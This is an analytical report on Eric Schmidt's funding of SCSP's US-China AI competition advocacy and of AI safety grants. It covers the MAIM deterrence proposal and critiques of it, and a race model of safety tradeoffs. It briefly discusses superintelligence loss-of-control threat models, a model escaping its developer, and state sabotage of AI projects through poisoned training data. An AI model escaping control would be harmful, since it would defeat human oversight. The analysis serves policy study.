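The authors call their theory of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return. The argument goes like this:

1. A state gets close to having superintelligence that no other state has.
2. Its rivals expect a disaster either way. If the state controls the AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
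3. The rivals are able to sabotage the project. The data centers are huge and vulnerable, and the companies' security is weak.
4. The rivals therefore threaten sabotage, and carry it out if the threat fails.
5. Every state can work this out in advance, so none makes an all-out attempt.

After spying on a project, a rival might secretly sabotage it by corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developer might not realize what had happened. If that wasn't enough, the rival could openly attack the data center's cooling or power systems, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

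For MAIM to work, each side has to remain vulnerable to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in 1972 for a similar reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that countries agree not to fortify their AI data centers, and that they build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also recommends that each side state what it would respond to and accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a facility without revealing its secrets.

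*Superintelligence Strategy* describes this standoff as temporary. The hope is that it will eventually give way to a slow recursion under international supervision, with an agreement to share the benefits.

Schmidt and his co-authors deny that they are calling for attacks and say they are describing a situation that already exists. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both. Schmidt and his co-authors predict that states would sabotage a project that frightened them enough, and they recommend keeping such sabotage possible.

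### Why they oppose a crash program

In November 2024 the congressional commission on China that David Lin of SCSP later addressed recommended a government program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build advanced AI first. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be a serious mistake. They argue that satellites could easily spot the site, and that many of the best researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. They also argue that China would have no reason to wait quietly while the United States built something that could dominate it.

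*Superintelligence Strategy* sketches how such a program might turn out. The program ends in American dominance only if China doesn't sabotage it, the United States gets ahead, people keep control of the AI, and the AI produces a decisive weapon. The paper doesn't give probabilities, but even if each condition had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had, all four would hold only about a quarter of the time. In the other outcomes, the two countries come closer to war, China wins, or everyone dies.

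Schmidt and his co-authors also reject a voluntary pause, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* nevertheless compares MAIM with a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting frontier AI, for an international moratorium enforced with airstrikes on illegal data centers if necessary. Yudkowsky would start with a treaty and back it with force, whereas Schmidt and his co-authors hope that agreements will follow from the threat.

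SCSP wants America to win by 2030, while "Superintelligence Strategy" says that deterrence moves the focus away from "winning the race to superintelligence." These positions are compatible as long as the competition is about chips, drones and factories, where the paper also favors American strength. They conflict if an American company gets close to superintelligence first. The goal of winning gives the company no reason to stop, whereas under MAIM the United States should hold back because it should expect China to interfere.

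*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article for a general audience published the same week, sounds more like SCSP. It describes MAIM as a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and says the United States should expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It mentions that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might sabotage an American project, but most of the article is about what America should do to its rivals, so a reader could easily take MAIM for a plan to stay ahead.

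### Whether rivals could see it coming

Jason Ross Arnold thinks the theory fails if countries can't tell how far along their rivals are. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he writes that countries can use spies and satellites to count chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had done so much with limited hardware.

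A mistake in either direction could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, the United States might take it for a superintelligence project and attack. Or the United States might overlook a real project until it was too late. The spying could also make things worse, because the secrets a country steals to learn how close its rival is would also help it catch up.

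Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which Schmidt did not co-write. It too appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to notice and act. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

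The disagreement about speed matters because MAIM works only if a recursion is fast enough to be decisive but slow enough to stop. A recursion could be both. Suppose China is six months behind when an American company starts a recursion that makes progress ten times faster. Six months later, the company has made five years' worth of progress, and China is about five years behind. That would terrify Beijing, but it would also have had six months to find out. If the same progress took only a week, sabotage would probably come too late.

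Wildeford and Delaney raise the possibility that AI will instead keep improving gradually and nobody will get a decisive lead. China might also stay close by stealing the best American model. In that case there may be nothing to deter.

### Whether the threat would work

Within days of the paper, RAND published a critique by the political scientists Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeats this objection in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild a damaged data center or move the training elsewhere.

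Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on very large data centers and on fragile chip supply chains, which a powerful state could block for months or years. They add that sabotage only has to delay a dangerous project until countries can agree on something more stable.

A harder problem for the proposal is that the threat might not deter anyone even if the sabotage worked. Rehman and colleagues observe that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy its project. If sabotage succeeded nine times out of ten, a country that raced would still have a one-in-ten chance of getting superintelligence, while a country that held back would have none. If the only penalty for racing is losing the project, racing may look like the better choice.

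Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying would have worse consequences than that. A country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research. If it also refused inspections and ignored warnings, its rivals would know it was seeking dominance and could consider "sober next steps." They don't specify these steps, but a country that sabotage had failed to stop would presumably face military force. This makes the threat more frightening, but it also means that MAIM deters a determined country mainly through the risk of war, which is the concern raised in the RAND critique.

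### Red lines and the risk of war

A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China should treat as justifying an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of a recursion, when a huge number of AIs are designing the next generation without people. They don't think the line has to be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet nobody has taken the grid down.

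A recursion is a much better red line than a vague term like AGI, but it is still imprecise, because companies already use AI to help with AI research and could hand over the rest gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja say most frontier companies plan to automate research fully, and they quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei on how a temporary lead could become a lasting one. This part of the proposal, at least, doesn't seem designed to protect Schmidt's investments, since it implies that other countries might have good reason to sabotage Anthropic, in which he reportedly has a stake.

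Even limited sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide to accept American dominance rather than risk such a response. Or they might misread the evidence and attack too early. Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

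Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics are really objecting to the race for superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even if no one had written about MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections should make a mistake less likely. They are partly right, but the paper also asks countries to develop more ways of attacking data centers and to leave their own exposed, both of which would make it easier to act rashly in a crisis.

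Mazarr would do nearly the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he wants America to hide, disperse and fortify its data centers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly over many small steps, so that no country has a reason to panic. If he's right, his approach is safer than MAIM. But if a recursion could put one country five years ahead in six months, a fortified data center would protect the project that everyone else most needed to stop, even if that project was about to lose control of its AI.

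The critics' objections weaken the claim that MAIM would be stable more than they weaken the argument against a Manhattan Project for AI. China could respond violently to such a program based on fear and a rough guess, even without a clear red line or a reliable way to sabotage it.

### What Schmidt has said since 2023

Schmidt's public statements about China vary more than the paper would suggest. In spring 2023, well-known technologists called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. Schmidt opposed it because it would "simply benefit China," according to Fortune (2023). He instead wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails. The paper's rejection of a voluntary pause two years later was consistent with his earlier position.

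Schmidt's estimate of China's position changed. In October 2023 he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was ahead in AI, and in November 2024 he told another that it was falling behind (Mao and Patel, 2024). In a Bloomberg interview, probably from around the same time, he said he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind. "I'm now wrong," he said, because Chinese companies had just released models that rivaled the best American ones (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*).

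Schmidt spoke at SCSP's expo in June 2025, three months after the paper came out. Fortune (2025) reported that he described a doomsday scenario in which a fast-moving competitor is only about six months behind the United States. That September, according to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025), he warned that America could lose to China because Chinese companies were very good at putting AI to practical use and their open-weight models were easier for other countries to adopt, even though export controls had slowed China's pursuit of AGI.

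Here Schmidt was close to Kyle Chan's view that China cares more about using AI widely than about reaching AGI first. This worry differs from the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. MAIM might stop a country from building superintelligence, but it would not stop Chinese companies from selling cheap, useful models around the world. Schmidt still talks about the more extreme possibility, however. At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, he discussed AI starting to improve itself within the next few years, as well as competition from Chinese robots, according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

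A video of Schmidt at an SCSP expo drew a lot of attention in China in June 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) that he said limits on chip sales to China had seemed to work but were starting to fail. He liked having a real competitor but disliked China's focus on open-source AI, because it was largely outside the control of the United States or anyone else. He also said that a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind, but the latest analysis put the gap at under six months.

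The date of this talk is uncertain. IT之家 places it at SCSP's second expo, in May 2026, but the second expo was in 2025. The site also describes Schmidt as a former chair of SCSP, while *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a transcript summary of what is probably the same talk, describes him as its chair.

On July 1, 2026, the Ukrainian news site ZN.ua published *Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року*, a report on Schmidt's public conversation with the economist Alan Blinder. The site puts China's lag in AI at half a year in its headline, but most of the article is about electricity. Schmidt mentioned that he now has a data center business, which gives him another financial interest in how fast the industry grows.

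On October 22, Schmidt spoke at the Masters of Scale Summit, a business conference in San Francisco. He said the gap between US and Chinese AI had shrunk from one or two years to about six months over the previous year or two, and predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models. He also said that the competition wasn't zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy, and that the two countries should talk and cooperate. The source is *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), a short Chinese-language item in the state newspaper China Daily (中国日报). It paraphrases him, so his exact words may have been more guarded, and the newspaper had an obvious reason to report his friendlier remarks.

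Schmidt changed his mind about how close China is to the United States in AI, but most of that change seems to have happened by the middle of 2025, when he was already describing China as six months behind. When he says the gap has shrunk, he may partly be comparing today's estimate with an earlier one of his that was too high. By Epoch's index, the American lead grew during 2025.

There is less evidence that Schmidt changed his mind about what to do. He opposed a pause but favored talks in 2023, rejected a voluntary pause again in 2025, and was calling for dialogue in 2026. His statement that China isn't an enemy also fits the paper, which describes China as a rational competitor with its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. It is harder to reconcile with SCSP's 2022 scenario of a Chinese victory.

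The best evidence that Schmidt adjusts his emphasis to his audience comes from one week in March 2025. He and his co-authors described the same idea to specialists as a standoff that would restrain every country, including the United States, and to TIME's readers as a way to keep America's advantage.

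## Whether the two kinds of giving help or hinder each other

SCSP and the Schmidts' AI safety grants seem to cost about the same per year, though the figures are poor enough that one could easily be twice the other.

### What each side gets

The only firm figure for SCSP is the roughly $2 million that the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation reported for the last three months of 2021, or about $8 million a year at that rate. The $13.4 million figure from Granted AI, probably for 2022, is less certain. SCSP now has other income too. Google returned as a sponsor of its expo in May 2026, according to SCSP (2026), and Pulse Augur's *SCSP AI+ Expo Gathers Tech Giants to Boost US Competitiveness*, a machine-written news summary, also lists OpenAI and Microsoft as sponsors.

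The first two rounds of safety grants came to about $16 million, and AI2050 has probably added $9 million to $23 million since 2024. The total is $25 million to $39 million over three years, or roughly $8 million to $13 million a year. Schmidt Sciences announced the $10 million for the first round, but the other figures are estimates.

The true amount for safety is probably higher, because this leaves out the large grants offered in 2026 and money that went through other groups. In 2023 the Schmidt Fund gave $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, whose other backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project, which has grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 grantees, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). How much of the £27 million came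 from Schmidt Sciences is unknown.

The SCSP figure is one year's spending, while the safety figure is a total of promised grants, which researchers may spend over several years. Academics also cost relatively little to fund. Michael Gable, SCSP's executive vice president, earned about $419,000 in 2024, according to ProPublica. That is more than the average first-round safety project received in total. Mark Greaves, the executive director of AI2050, earned $452,000, so Gable's pay isn't a sign of favoritism toward SCSP.

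| | SCSP | AI safety science |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $13.4 million in one year, probably 2022 | Roughly $8 million to $13 million a year in grants, 2024 to 2026 |
| People | 44 staff on its own website | 47 projects in two rounds, plus some AI2050 fellows |
| Main audience | US officials and lawmakers | AI researchers, developers and government testers |
| Output | Reports, memos, private commissions, an expo | Papers, tests and methods for supervising AI |
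| Stated goal | America wins the technology competition by 2030 | People can understand, predict and control the risks of frontier AI |

The staff count is approximate. Wikipedia's *Special Competitive Studies Project* gives 52, and some people on SCSP's page may work part time.

Equal budgets wouldn't mean equal influence. SCSP tries to redirect government money, and its fusion commission asked for $10 billion, more than 700 times what SCSP appears to have spent in 2022. In early 2025, SCSP also advised the Trump administration to create a Pentagon budget for AI, software and automation outside the annual budget cycle, according to Defense Daily. A good safety test could also have a large effect if every major developer adopted it, but researchers would first have to invent it.

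### Using a lead to make AI safer

A company six months ahead of its rivals could spend three months on extra testing and still be ahead, but a company with a one-week lead couldn't. If SCSP helps lengthen the American lead and Schmidt Sciences' grantees work out how to use the extra time, each kind of giving makes the other more valuable. Safety could also help America compete, because, as the Commission argued in 2021, officials won't use AI systems they don't trust.

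Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal paired a slowdown with tighter chip controls for much the same reason. The controls would help his company, but the slowdown would restrict it.

But SCSP rarely asks anyone to use the lead for safety. Its response to the AI Action Plan did not discuss the plan's testing of frontier models, in the same month that Schmidt Sciences joined the Alignment Project. SCSP could have urged the government's testers to use methods from the research its donor was funding, and doing so would not have weakened its argument about China.

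### A donor with many interests

SCSP may have missed that opportunity because its staff don't think of the safety grants as their concern. The Schmidts fund many things. Schmidt Sciences has five research areas, only one of which is AI. In late 2025 it committed $45 million to research on the carbon cycle and $11 million to the humanities and AI, according to Granted AI. It is also building a space telescope with a larger mirror than Hubble's. The Schmidt Fund's grants for 2024 include $10 million for the Obama Presidential Center and $2 million to study seaweed as an industrial raw material.

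Even within AI, the foundation's grants don't follow one plan. It gave $21.4 million over 2023 and 2024 to Kyutai, a Paris lab that does open-source AI research. That is more than the two dedicated rounds of safety grants combined. Kyutai would be an odd choice for a donor who cared only about American leadership. The foundation gave another $19.2 million to FutureHouse, which builds AI systems that do scientific research. These grants make AI more capable, and they have no obvious connection to China or safety.

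The audiences barely overlap either. SCSP invites defense contractors and federal agencies to its expo. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* (2026), the call for safety proposals, appeared on an opportunities board for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe.

The two arms have some links besides the shared foundation and the SCSP director who came from Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, which gave the first safety grantees access to its models, reportedly sponsored SCSP's expo. A vice president at Google, another expo sponsor, co-chairs AI2050. Both arms are also interested in fusion. The Schmidt Fund gave $6 million to MIT's fusion center in 2024, the year SCSP started its fusion commission. None of this shows that SCSP's staff use the safety research or that the grantees pay attention to SCSP.

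So the two programs were probably planned separately. They could still affect each other, as a highway department can undo an air quality agency's work without either knowing the other's plans.

### Why urgency might do harm

SCSP tells officials that the years until 2030 will decide the contest with China. An official who believes this has reason to oppose any rule that would delay American companies by three months, even a good rule. Safety research can't fully make up for that, because even when scientists show that a model needs more work, somebody has to be willing to wait.

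*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The version that is easiest to follow has two teams that know each other's ability.

Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

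Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by D and chooses safety s. The trailing team has two options:

- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI is safe with probability s, so the trailing team can expect s(1 − e).
- **Overtake by cutting corners.** It has to reduce its own safety to just below s − D, so it can expect about s − D.

The trailing team holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. If the leader took more precautions than that, its rival would overtake it with a more dangerous AI. The leader can therefore raise s only to D/e without losing, or to 1 if D/e is more than 1.

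With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving e raises s to 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each added unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. This report extends their model by letting the reduction be k units. The trailing team then has to lower its safety below s − D/k to overtake, and the same steps give s = D/(ke).

| Situation | D | e | k | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
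|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Half the enmity | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Twice the lead | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Half the cost of safety | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Twice the lead and half the cost | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Safety research could lower k, for instance if an automated test replaced weeks of expert work. Competition policy could raise D. These gains multiply, so the Schmidts' two programs might reinforce each other, as the last row shows.

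But competition policy could also raise enmity, e. Suppose e starts at 0.5, so that s is 0.4. If a campaign doubles both the lead and e, s stays at 0.4 because the added enmity cancels the benefit of the longer lead. If the campaign doubles e without lengthening the lead, s falls to 0.2.

SCSP's 2022 account of a Chinese victory is close to an argument for a high e, or enmity. It describes a world in which China's technology works well and the result is terrible for everyone else. SCSP might be right about that. The formula shows how enmity affects safety, but it can't be used to judge how much enmity a rival deserves.

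It also matters whose enmity rises. Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same level of enmity, e, but the trailing team's decision is what limits the leader's safety. If America is ahead, what matters is how badly China's leaders would take an American victory. In the model, frightening American officials does no harm by itself, but it does if Beijing responds to American mobilization by becoming more hostile. The Chinese commentators who see the whole American debate as containment are evidence that it might.

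The idea that a national lead makes AI safer also has a weakness here, because D is the leader's advantage over its nearest rival, and an American company's nearest rival may be another American company. Export controls could put China a year further behind without giving OpenAI any more time to be careful, because Anthropic and Google would be just as close.

### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they didn't make to their model. Teams might know each other's abilities only roughly, feel more hostile toward some rivals than others, or be unsure how safe their precautions are. A more realistic race would also unfold over time instead of skipping to the end. The model has one winner and one chance of disaster, whereas real companies release new AI models every few months and learn from the failures of earlier ones.

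The model also has no government to punish a team that cuts corners. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader suggested adding a regulator. The discussion also includes the objection that developers need some kinds of safety just to make AI work in the real world. For those kinds, k might be zero or negative, since a more reliable product sells better, and companies would pay for the research themselves. Philanthropy would then be most useful for precautions that only slow a company down.

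Safety research won't always make caution easier, either. A better test may reveal a problem that takes six months to fix. That information is valuable, but a developer in a close race might regret running the test.

SCSP puts a lot of work into measuring who is ahead, and it wants a government office to do the same. One of the paper's results suggests that this knowledge can make disaster more likely. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. The result isn't a good reason to stop measuring, though, because when enmity is low, the teams can be safer if they all know each other's abilities than if each knows only its own. Governments also need to know what their rivals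 are doing to verify an agreement or to make Schmidt's proposed deterrence work.

Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about how much a team gains by cutting corners, beyond favoring technologies where the gain is small. They were more hopeful about reducing enmity between teams, and suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and running joint projects. Schmidt Sciences' published research is a modest example of sharing. SCSP also wants joint projects, but with allies rather than its rivals in the race.

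### What officials did with the lead

In September 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies wanted to use some of the American lead to slow down, but Republican leaders refused and gave China as a reason. This is strong evidence that a lead doesn't automatically become time for safety. Politicians who think they are ahead can worry as much about losing the lead as they would about catching up.

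It's much weaker evidence against SCSP. House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that AI companies could regulate themselves, so he might have opposed a moratorium even if China had no AI industry. Trump has his own long-standing views on China. SCSP made AI more dangerous only if its work strengthened officials' belief in the race, that belief changed their decisions, and the rules they rejected were good ones. Any of these could be false.

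SCSP's part in spreading the belief is hard to isolate. Fortune described Schmidt's view of AI, business and defense as once confined to futurists and think tank researchers but becoming the consensus by 2025. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, compares SCSP's May 2024 strategy with "Situational Awareness," an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that made the race to superintelligence a popular subject a month later. The post concludes that fairly mainstream policy discussions in Washington were already moving in that direction. SCSP may have helped cause this, or it may have recorded what its many friends in government already thought.

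By September 2026 even people with no stake in the AI race were discussing safety in terms of competition with China. That month, the Brookings podcast episode *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) covered catastrophic risk, regulation and the rivalry together. The title's question is fair, but it makes caution the position that needs defending. Asking whether America could keep racing without losing control of AI would put the burden on those who favor racing.

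Concern about rivals can also win support for safety measures, and officials who ignore ethical arguments may respond to warnings about terrorists. The administration behind the Action Plan disliked "burdensome" AI rules but still included tests for biological and chemical weapons risks. The American and Chinese governments agreed on human control of nuclear weapons because each feared what the other's machines might do.

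This works best for dangers that involve an enemy. Officials who think about AI mainly as a contest may not know how to treat the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, because that risk doesn't depend on a rival country. *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to solve this by presenting loss of control in one country as a threat to all the others, and in that paper Schmidt does more to connect competition with safety than SCSP has.

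A simple experiment would help show how much the race framing matters. Researchers could give congressional staff the same proposal, say a three-month delay for models that fail a safety test, and mention China to only half of them. If support were much lower in that half, it would strengthen the case that SCSP's message does harm. But the experiment would only measure what staff say about an imaginary rule, and a vote on a real one would also involve companies, constituents and party leaders.

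### Two other donors

Most foundations that care about national security give money to outside experts. The Smith Richardson Foundation's recent grants include $400,000 each to the American Foreign Policy Council and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and $300,000 to CSIS, according to Kindora's *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc*. The Smith Richardson Foundation's 2009 statement of aims already included work on how the military should deal with "near-peer competitors," so its interests overlap with SCSP's.

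The $13.4 million for SCSP is more than 30 times the size of either $400,000 grant, and it went to a group that the donor, Schmidt, founded and chairs. SCSP's staff would have to persuade Schmidt in order to change the group's position on China, while a think tank that relies on several foundations can change its position and lose only one of them.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, signed the 2023 letter calling for the pause that Schmidt opposed, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published it. Tallinn also backs the AI Safety Fund, as Schmidt does, so two donors who disagree about racing have funded the same safety research. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, which suggests that owning part of an AI company doesn't determine a donor's view on slowing down.

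Tallinn's support for a pause and his safety grants both favor caution. The Schmidts' safety grants may be just as good, but the policy organization they fund has given officials few reasons to wait for those grants' results.
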